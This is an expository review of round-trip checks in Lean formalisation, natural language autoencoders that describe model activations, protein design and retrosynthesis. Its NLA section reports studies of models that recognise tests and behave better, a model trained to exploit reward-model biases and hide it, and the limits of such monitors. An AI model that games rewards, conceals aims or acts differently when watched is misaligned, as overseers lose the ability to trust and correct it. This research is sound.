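Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, keep back-translation but add checks that don't depend on anyone's reading. They were translating a large reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One model translates each Lean statement into English with the programmer's comments removed, since they might reveal the intended meaning. A second model compares the English translation with the source, and GPT-5.5 also compares the Lean statement directly with the source.

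A numerical check then evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points, using an independent software library. The library's values serve as anchors. This can catch errors in the source as well as in the translation. One problem that the researchers tested claims that, for a certain kind of function f, a single constant C satisfies an inequality for every m and every z of size at most 1. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the inequality reduces to

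|z| ≤ C|z|².

Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no fixed C can satisfy as z approaches zero. The Lean translation was accurate, so back-translation correctly found no difference, but the original claim was false. The numerical check, in contrast, can miss an inaccurate translation if the translated statement is true. It would always pass the trivial version of the extreme value theorem, which is true at every point one could try.

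The third check looks for theorems that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other. Any statement follows from the assumption that n is both even and odd, for example. In one case, the source listed the zeros of a function in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version required their real parts to increase. No list containing all the zeros can meet that requirement, so the assumptions were contradictory. Lean accepted the proof, and the model that compared the back-translation with the source judged the Lean version faithful, as did every other method the researchers tried. A program exposes such cases by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the original proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion.

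The table compares the combined checks with GPT-5.5 reading both statements once. The percentages and likelihood ratios are calculated from the published counts.

| Source of the statements | Combined: right accepted | Combined: wrong accepted | Likelihood ratio | GPT-5.5: right accepted | GPT-5.5: wrong accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Douglas's own project | 54.9% | 1.7% | 32 | 82.4% | 9.7% | 8.5 |
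| *Beyond Compilation* | 61.6% | 2.8% | 22 | 88.6% | 9.4% | 9.4 |
| ProofNet, undergraduate mathematics | 85.3% | 6.9% | 12 | 92.0% | 12.7% | 7.2 |

A pass from the combined checks is much stronger evidence that a statement is correct, mainly because far fewer wrong statements pass. However, the checks also reject up to 45% of correct statements, which someone then has to review. The highest ratio comes from the researchers' own project, where some of the wrong statements imitated errors they had already seen, so it may not hold for other projects. The design also doesn't separate the effect of back-translation from that of the direct comparison.

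Some statements labeled "correct" in these collections had defects. In the *Beyond Compilation* set, the numerical check flagged 41 such statements, and experts found a real defect in every one, usually in the English source. The numerical check works only on statements that a computer can evaluate, but for those statements its flags were far more reliable than the language models' flags.

People can settle the statement of a famous conjecture long before anyone proves it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, more than a year before Alpöge released the proof. An AI system that proves a statement already in the library has had no chance to alter its meaning, whether by accident or to make the task easier.

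The definitions behind such a statement could still be wrong, but proving known theorems with them can help test them. The same project proved Dirichlet's nineteenth-century theorem on prime numbers in arithmetic progressions, which relies on the family of functions that includes the Riemann zeta function. A seriously mistaken definition would probably have made that proof impossible. Someone who wants to know what a 17-million-line proof establishes must still read its final statement and the definitions it uses, but Lean can check the rest.

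## Rebuilding a model's internal state from a description of it

A language model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. It computes one list for each token at each layer, or stage of calculation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each list has 3,584 numbers. Training adjusted the calculation that produces these numbers until the model predicted text well, and nobody assigned them meanings. A reader therefore can't look up what they mean the way they can look up the definitions used in a Lean statement.

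An overseer can see a model's input and output, but many accounts of what happened in between would fit both. If a model gives an unusually careful answer, its activations might reflect an upset user, a suspicion that the conversation is a test, or neither. Asking the model doesn't settle which, because its reply is another output that could be wrong.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the missing answer key with a round trip. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the code is a passage of English. (A 2022 proposal to reward answers that help rebuild a model's state rests on a similar idea.)

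### From numbers to words and back

The method uses three copies of the model under study. The first stays unchanged and supplies activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The second, called the verbalizer or forward model, receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The third, called the reconstructor or backward model, receives only that description and outputs a list of numbers as its attempt to rebuild the activation.

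If h is an activation, V(h) its description and R(V(h)) the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

To compute the squared term, one subtracts the two lists entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to it is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, the squared error is 0.08 in both cases, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

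Plain copies of the model failed at this task because the verbalizer, which had never received an activation in place of a word, wrote nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for low reconstruction error, while training the reconstructor on the new descriptions. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

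The loss does not require descriptions to be readable or true. They stay readable because of the initial training and a penalty for drifting too far from the style learned there.

The two lists of numbers can be compared exactly, so this round trip avoids having to judge whether two English texts mean the same thing. But multiplying by 0.8 was a good check on the price of the shirt because the overseer already had the right backward map. Here, the reconstructor learns what the words stand for from the verbalizer's own descriptions, so a low error may mean that the descriptions are true, or only that the reconstructor has learned to decode them.

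### Evidence from outside the round trip

To find out whether the descriptions carry real information, the researchers had to look beyond the reconstruction score. In one experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned rabbits several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference Δ. Then they pushed the model's actual activation in that direction:

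h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. Without the push, the second line ended with "a starving rabbit". When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 50%, and some of the failures were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

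The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push might only have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and pushed the activation at a single token to match the edit. Odd answers became much more common, and a random push had less effect. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

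Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affected the choice. But they point out that it could equally have been a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular output, rather than a belief about rewards. The same intervention would have worked in those cases too.

Safety testers have a more pressing use for NLAs, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Nobody can look up whether the model really believed it was in a test. The researchers therefore changed three things that ought to make such a belief more or less likely:

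- *Tests and ordinary use.* Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, in which the model never wrote that it suspected anything, and on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations was under 1%.
- *Steering.* The researchers pushed activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose with the first kind of push and fell with the second.
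- *Realism.* They rewrote test questions to sound like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results support comparisons between conditions, but the percentages themselves mean little. A transcript is flagged if any of its 50 descriptions refers to a test, so even if only one description in 1,000 did so by mistake, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be flagged. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom came from the relevant passage. Šekrst and Geld add that an activation that only reflected artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to all three changes in the same way.

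A planted secret gives firmer evidence because the right answer is known. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

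The success rate was low and depended on the layer. An NLA for a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned reward models. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours auditors found. And since the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, it may have used what that model had learned from the invented documents rather than the activations. An auditor might not mind where a lead came from, but the source matters for deciding whether an NLA's descriptions are really based on activations.

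*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids that problem by using NLAs on models they had not been trained for. Each of four models had three altered versions, and each version hinted at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalizers were trained for the unaltered models, so they could not have memorised the word, yet their descriptions stated it at 14% to 27% of token positions. However, a verbalizer may reproduce the text the model is processing, and hints in that text can reveal the word.

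In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the altered models. The subtraction should remove much of what comes from the text alone, so the NLA is less likely to have guessed the word from hints.

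### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A description can carry information even when some of its statements are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split descriptions into claims about the text the model had read, and had another model check each one. Broad claims were accurate more often than specific ones. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy was 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about people, places and other named things, and 24% for details.

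The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Repetition was a better sign, since claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore read NLA descriptions for recurring themes and put little weight on single details.

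*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result from training NLAs on three open models. Unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose, and an index combining the two correlated with the FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These figures show that better reconstruction didn't prevent false claims, but not that it caused them, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly.

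The same researchers tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the checkable claims in their descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a language model given only the descriptions correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text, and picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

In one example, a text stated that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the model's internal state gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but a reader still learns from the description that the text is about somebody's real name.

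Zhang and Turner tested how far this can go by training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from deliberately false examples. They told Claude to write nonsense related to each text. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. They then ran the usual reinforcement learning and compared the resulting NLA with an ordinary one.

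| Initial examples | Final FVE | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, though one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful than it was at the start.

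This is partly because even the false examples usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstruction depends heavily on that word. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each of Claude's guesses, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn.

Training did remove words that carried no information. Zhang and Turner ended every initial example with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping to tell one activation from another.

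These experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used, and a single language model judged the claims. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so the low percentages may not hold for larger models. The experiments do show that descriptions can be almost entirely false even when the FVE is high.

### Identifying something and describing it truly

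As a simple comparison, suppose a lost-property office holds 1,000 umbrellas, and Anna writes that hers is red, has a wooden handle and came from a shop in Paris. Only one umbrella is red with a wooden handle, so the clerk finds it, even though she actually bought it in Rome.

The clerk found the right umbrella because the true details ruled out the other 999, and the false one did not point to any of them. The clerk's success is therefore no evidence for the claim about Paris. Ten yes-or-no details are enough to identify one object among 1,000 if each halves the number remaining, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A longer description can identify its object and still contain many false details.

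A false detail can even help the reconstructor. If Anna always writes "Paris" for things she bought in Rome, a clerk who has handled many of her forms will learn to look for an Italian label. The reconstructor can learn similar patterns because it has seen many of the verbalizer's descriptions alongside the right activations.

To test the claim about Paris, we would have to compare Anna's form with a copy that said "Rome" instead of "Paris", and see whether anything about the umbrella favoured one of them. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) ran both kinds of comparison on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the candidate whose activation was closer to the real one won.

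In the first comparison, the NLA's description of an activation from one conversation was compared with eight descriptions from other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons across 40 conversations. In the second, a language model rewrote the description to make one claim false while keeping almost everything else the same, once changing "trademark" to "copyright" in an account of a user's question. The original description won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

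If an overseer has two such descriptions and no idea which is true, a win for one of them has a likelihood ratio of 0.602/0.398, or about 1.5. The angles between the activations show why it is so low:

| Change to the description | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Description from a different conversation | 23.86° |

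Even with the original description, the reconstruction was about 22° away from the real activation. Rewording the description while keeping it true made the reconstruction less accurate than making it false while keeping nearly the same words.

The descriptions don't seem to rely on a hidden channel like those that researchers have found in image translation. If they did, a rewrite by an outside model should have damaged the reconstruction badly. A typical rewrite that kept the meaning did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting another conversation's description, although about one in 20 did more than a quarter as much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

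Denamganaï's scorer could compare each description with the real activation, which no human overseer can do. In that respect, 60.2% is higher than an overseer could expect. But the experiment also assumes that the NLA's original description was true, which is doubtful. When Lek and colleagues tested a released NLA for the same model on other texts, 92.6% of its checkable claims were unsupported or contradicted. If an original claim was already false, the rewrite replaced one false claim with another, and the scorer had no true version to pick.

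If only half of the altered claims had been true to begin with, and the scorer did no better than chance on the rest, an overall success rate of 60.2% would mean about 70% on the claims that went from true to false. The study also covers only one NLA and a small number of conversations. All its false claims came from editing, whereas an overseer would face false claims that a verbalizer generates on its own.

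### Rewarding more than a single guess

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. An ordinary reconstructor has to return a single activation, and its best choice depends only on the average of all the activations that the description leaves possible. For activations of length 1, the smallest expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average out to zero, as do all four directions together, so the smallest expected error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer has given true and useful information and earned nothing for it.

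Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies somewhere between right and up, the word "horizontal" identifies the original as right. The verbalizer earns a higher reward when its description makes the noise easier to remove, summed over many noise levels. In the example, "horizontal" is now worth about one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

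The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that the same researchers trained.

| Model | Method | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
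| Apertus-v1.5-8B | ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced false claims on all three models while keeping the descriptions about as informative, but most of the checkable claims were still wrong. The new reward still doesn't compare a description with the text, so an invented name can increase the reward if it helps to remove noise. Flow-NLA was also slightly worse for two of the three models at predicting whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. One language model made all the judgments. Lek and colleagues also acknowledge that the runs differed in other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

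### Claims with no text to check them against

These counts of true and false claims cover only claims about the text the model had read, and leave out the claims that make NLAs attractive, which are about what the model is doing with that text.

Šekrst and Geld imagine an activation that occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description mentions those words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone might be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the part about bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new wording shifted the reconstruction. The example is hypothetical, but Denamganaï's measurements suggest that such shifts can be tiny.

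They argue that intervening in the model is a better test. Earlier research at Anthropic examined how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern associated with Texas appeared inside the model before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have had this effect if the Texas pattern had played no part in the answer. The experiments with the rhyme and the reward also intervene in the model. They support the particular descriptions that the researchers edited, but they don't show that the next description from the same NLA will be accurate.

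Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as leads to confirm by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice fails where it matters most, since a deployed model with a hidden aim has no planted answer to check against. That is largely fair, but some leads can be confirmed without one. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data, though a hidden intention might not leave similar evidence there.

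Denamganaï suggests creating the internal state on purpose. An experimenter could push a model's activations in a known direction, such as one associated with a particular personality, while keeping the text the same. The two versions of the model would share one transcript, so anyone who read only the transcript could do no better than guess which was which. If the NLA's descriptions let a reader tell them apart, the information must have come from the activations. The experimenter would still have to confirm separately that the push had produced the intended state, for instance by letting the model continue the text and judging what it wrote.

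## Designed proteins and synthesis routes, where the laboratory settles the answer

A laboratory can make a designed protein and measure what it does, so researchers can count how many bad designs had passed a round trip on the computer. Descriptions of a model's hidden aim are harder to check, because nobody can look up whether they are true.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Their order, or sequence, largely determines the shape into which the chain folds. Protein designers start with the shape they want, perhaps one that fits snugly against another protein, and look for a sequence that folds into it. A chain of 80 amino acids has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences, which is too many to try them all.

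A protein designer chooses a target structure, and a program solves the forward problem by proposing a sequence for it. To work backwards, the designer uses another program, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, to predict the structure that this sequence will fold into, and compares the prediction with the target.

With a perfect predictor, this check would be as conclusive as verifying a factorization by multiplying the factors. Many sequences fold into nearly the same shape, and any sequence that folds into the target structure is correct by definition. But real predictors only approximate how the molecule folds.

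### Scores for agreement and confidence

The usual measure of agreement is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. A program lays the predicted structure over the intended one as closely as it can and measures how far apart the matching atoms are:

RMSD = √( (1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the positions of atom i in the two structures, and N is the number of atoms. RMSD is measured in ångströms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre. If 90 of 100 atoms match exactly and the other ten are each 5 Å off, the RMSD is √2.5, or about 1.6 Å. The RMSD can therefore be low even when one small region has a sizeable error, and that region may be the one that matters.

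Predictors also attach confidence scores to their own output:

- pLDDT rates the local structure around each amino acid, from 0 to 100 (some papers rescale it to run from 0 to 1).
- pAE is the error, in ångströms, that the predictor expects in the position of one amino acid relative to another. When two proteins are meant to bind, designers average it over pairs with one amino acid in each protein and call the result ipAE. Lower is better.
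- ipTM and the newer ipSAE rate how the two proteins fit together, from 0 to 1.

Of these measures, only the RMSD compares the prediction with the designer's target structure. The predictor calculates its confidence scores without using the target.

The share of designs that pass depends heavily on the thresholds. *AlphaDesign* describes a method that uses AlphaFold both to make designs and to judge them. In these computational checks, which are not laboratory tests, 39.1% of its shorter designs passed with an RMSD below 2 Å and a pLDDT above 70, but 6% passed with an RMSD below 1 Å and an ipAE below 10 Å.

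### How often passing designs work

Much of the laboratory evidence concerns binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023), in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, distinguished two ways a binder can fail. Its sequence may not fold into the intended shape, or it may fold correctly but not attach to the target. They reanalysed about a million designs that an earlier project had tested in the laboratory, and found that AlphaFold2 could partly separate the binders from the rest. The ipAE score was the best measure for this, ahead of the RMSD.

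They then tried it on new designs for four targets. For each target they tested about 15,000 designs that had passed older, physics-based filters, and about 5,000 that also had an ipAE below 10 Å. At two binding sites where both groups contained binders, the AlphaFold2 group's success rate was 8 times as high at one and 30 times as high at the other. The AlphaFold2 group also contained binders for two targets where the physics-only group had none. Even so, fewer than 1% of the designs worked.

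AlphaFold2 often misplaced the binder, so Bennett and colleagues gave it the designed arrangement as a starting guess. This looks like cheating, a bit like showing a back-translator the original text. With the starting guess, AlphaFold2's predictions came within 2 Å of the experimental structure for all five complexes that had one. In three of the five, the prediction was closer to the experimental structure than the design was, so AlphaFold2 wasn't simply copying the design. But all five were successful binders, so they don't show how often the starting guess makes a bad design look good.

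The published figures for single proteins are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin, 2026) collected designs from 11 older studies that had not used AlphaFold to choose what to test. A design counted as a success if the laboratory could produce it, it dissolved without clumping, and it had the right mix of helices and sheets. Of the 570 designs in the main analysis, 39% succeeded, compared with 57% of those in the half with the highest confidence scores.

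That puts about 162 of the 222 successes (73%) and 123 of the 348 failures (35%) in the top half. The likelihood ratio is 0.73/0.35, or about 2, no better than for a single attempt to recover a hidden number in a word problem.

The reasons for failure help explain this. About 65% of the failed designs did not dissolve properly or clumped together, and another 16% could not be produced well. Developers train structure predictors on the shapes of proteins, not on whether a protein clumps in a test tube. Comparing shapes can therefore miss a failure, even if the predicted shape is exactly right. Garcia and colleagues did not have the intended structures, so their figures measure the value of confidence, not of agreement with them.

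For binders, the broadest comparison is the meta-analysis *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025), which covers 3,766 tested designs and 15 targets. It compares predictors by average precision, which is higher when binders are ranked nearer the top of the list. To calculate it, one goes down the list, notes at each binder what share of the designs so far were binders, and averages those shares. If the binders are first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The best single predictor of success was ipSAE calculated with AlphaFold3, whose average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE.

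*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) used the same collection to compare newer predictors. Of the 3,532 designs in this comparison, 391 had bound their targets, a base rate of 11%.

| Score used to rank the designs | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the designed complex, three predictors combined | 0.45 |
| Confidence, AlphaFold3 | 0.55 |
| Confidence, ESMFold2 | 0.61 |
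| Confidence, ESMFold2-Fast | 0.62 |
| Confidence, three predictors combined | 0.66 |
| Confidence and agreement, three predictors combined | 0.65 |

The three combined predictors are the two versions of ESMFold2 and Protenix v2. Agreement, the literal round trip, was the weakest score in the table, and adding it to the confidence scores did not help. This may be partly because a binding test counts a protein as a success even if it attaches in an unintended position.

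Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, then had two Claude models run the whole design process for 16 targets, using open-source programs for design and prediction. Two outside laboratories tested the designs. On the 15 targets that gave usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, as did 49% of the designs that Claude had ranked first. All the tested designs had already passed the computer checks. The success rates are far higher than those of 2023, though the targets and the design methods also differ.

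An overseer who had only the confidence scores could hardly have predicted which targets would go badly. Across three targets, only 4 of 210 designs bound, and the median scores were between 0.68 and 0.70. Across two others, 73 of 180 designs bound, and the median scores were 0.72.

Base rates matter here as much as they do for hard questions. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used an older set of more than 479,000 designs, of which only 1,385, or about 0.3%, were binders. If a design from that set passed a check with a likelihood ratio of 30, the chance that it was a binder would still be only 8%.

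### Checking a recipe for a molecule

Chemists face a similar inverse problem when they need to work out what to make a molecule from. In retrosynthesis, a model called a planner proposes starting materials for a target molecule, and a second model, the reaction predictor, predicts what those materials would produce. Chemists call the reaction predictor the forward model because it follows the direction of the reaction, but in the round trip it does the backward step.

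*Predicting retrosynthetic pathways using a combined linguistic model and hyper-graph exploration strategy* (Schwaller, Petraglia and colleagues, 2019) defined two measures that are easy to confuse. *Round-trip accuracy* is the share of a planner's suggestions from which the reaction predictor gets back the target. *Coverage* is the share of targets with at least one such suggestion. If a planner makes ten suggestions for every target and exactly one of them passes each time, its coverage is 100% and its round-trip accuracy is 10%.

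These measures were introduced because a molecule can often be made in several ways, while a database usually records only one or two. Comparing suggestions with the recorded answer alone would mark good alternatives as wrong.

Their own results showed a weakness of the new measure. On one set of molecules, a planner trained on public patent data had a round-trip accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 71.1% for one trained on a commercial database, but chemists rated the second planner much higher. The first often produced routes that repeatedly attached and removed a protecting group for no purpose. Each step was believable chemistry on its own, so these routes passed the round-trip check.

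A reaction predictor can also reject good suggestions when it is wrong. *DiffER²* (2026) used a predictor that was right about 91% of the time on a standard benchmark. The paper warns that the predictor probably did worse on planners' suggestions, because these leave out the reagents, such as solvents and catalysts, that it normally receives among its inputs.

Accepting bad suggestions is the more serious problem. Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus*, point out that developers usually train reaction predictors only on reactions that worked. If a planner suggests two chemicals that would not react, the predictor still predicts the most likely product, because its training data contained no failed reactions. If the planner was trained on the same patents, that product may well be the target.

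Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Molecule Synthesizability via Retrosynthetic Planning and Reaction Prediction*, measured how often this happens. Their planner found complete routes, often with several reactions, for 1,027 molecules. They judged 638 of the routes feasible and 389 infeasible, using known routes, a chemical database and their own expertise, without trying the reactions in a laboratory.

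| | Routes | Passed the round trip | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible, matching a known route | 526 | 510 | 97.0% |
| Feasible, judged by hand | 112 | 89 | 79.5% |
| Infeasible | 389 | 185 | 47.6% |

Overall, 93.9% of the feasible routes passed, compared with 47.6% of the infeasible ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2. A pass therefore raised the probability that a route was feasible from 62% to 76%.

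Even that may be too favourable, because the reaction predictor's training data probably included many of the right answers. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 916,000 reactions, apparently the entire collection from which the known routes came. For the feasible routes that they had to judge by hand, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.7. It may also have fallen because those routes were harder or because some of the judgments were wrong.

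Despite these problems, some researchers use the predictor to define a correct answer. *Representation-Guided Discrete Molecular Graph Retrosynthesis* (2026) counts a suggestion as correct if it either matches the recorded materials or passes the round trip. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *DiffER²* reports a round-trip accuracy of 53.8% for a planner called R-SMILES when it makes one suggestion per molecule. Another 2026 paper reports 81.6% for the same planner, apparently on the same benchmark. A different reaction predictor could explain the gap, but a mix-up between accuracy and coverage could not, because the two are identical when there is only one suggestion.

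### The inverse crime

In an inverse problem, one measures an effect and works out its cause, for example by using voltages on the skin to map the inside of the body. Researchers often test a method on simulated measurements, because they know the right answer to a simulation. Applied mathematicians call it an *inverse crime* to make such a test too easy by using the same or nearly the same theoretical ingredients to produce the data and to invert them (Wirgin 2004, *The inverse crime*).

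Suppose an engineer writes a program that calculates the sea's depth from the time an echo takes to return. The program assumes that sound travels at 1,500 metres per second. To test it, she simulates an echo from a depth of 300 metres using the same speed. The simulated echo takes 600/1,500 = 0.4 seconds, and the program gives 300 metres.

If sound in this stretch of water really travels at 1,450 metres per second, a real echo takes 0.414 seconds and the program reports a depth of 310 metres. The simulation could not have revealed the mistake, because it used the same assumed speed as the program. If the engineer had assumed 3,000 metres per second in both, she would still have got exactly 300 metres in the simulation, but the program's answer at sea would have been more than twice the true depth.

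Let A be the assumed model and T the real process. The test computes A⁻¹(A(x)), which equals x for any invertible A. In use, the program computes A⁻¹(T(x)), which equals x only if A and T agree on x.

*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a paper on imaging with electrical currents, still recommends such a test as a first step, because a program that fails it must contain a bug. It then advises simulating the data with an independent model, or at least dividing the simulated body into a different and much finer mesh.

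Current papers on machine learning follow similar advice. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a method on waves simulated with one numerical scheme and tests it on waves simulated with less accurate ones. This can expose a method that depends on the quirks of one scheme, but it would not expose a mistake in the physical equations if all the schemes solve the same equations.

Wirgin traces the term to a textbook by David Colton and Rainer Kress, which says the simulation should have "no connection to the inverse solver". He asks what anyone could reconstruct without any connection. The simulation and the solver have to describe the same physical process, but they shouldn't share the same mistakes.

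### Using one predictor to optimise and to check

If a protein designer searches for a sequence that AlphaFold predicts will fold into the right shape, then checking that sequence with AlphaFold is a version of the inverse crime, because the search guarantees that it will pass.

Most real searches are less extreme, but they still tend to select designs that the predictor overrates. Suppose the predictor's score for a design is s = q + e, where q is the design's real quality and e is the predictor's error, and that q and e are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread and an average of zero. Designs with a score of s then have an average quality of s/2, because choosing a high score selects equally for good designs and for errors that raise the score.

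A design that scores 4 therefore has an expected quality of 2. Running the same predictor again gives 4. A second predictor with unrelated errors of the same size would give 2 on average, which is the right figure. If the errors of the two predictors have a correlation of ρ, the second score will on average be

s(1 + ρ)/2

With ρ = 0.6 it comes to 3.2, so a partly related predictor removes only some of the exaggeration.

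BindCraft, a widely used program for designing binders, comes close to this situation. According to *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025), it adjusts a sequence step by step to improve the scores from a version of AlphaFold. Another program, ProteinMPNN, then rewrites the parts away from the binding surface, AlphaFold2 predicts the structure again, and physics-based scores filter out implausible designs. *ProtDBench* warns that such a search can settle on sequences that exploit quirks of the predictor and have no biological meaning, and that checking them with a related predictor would overstate the success rate.

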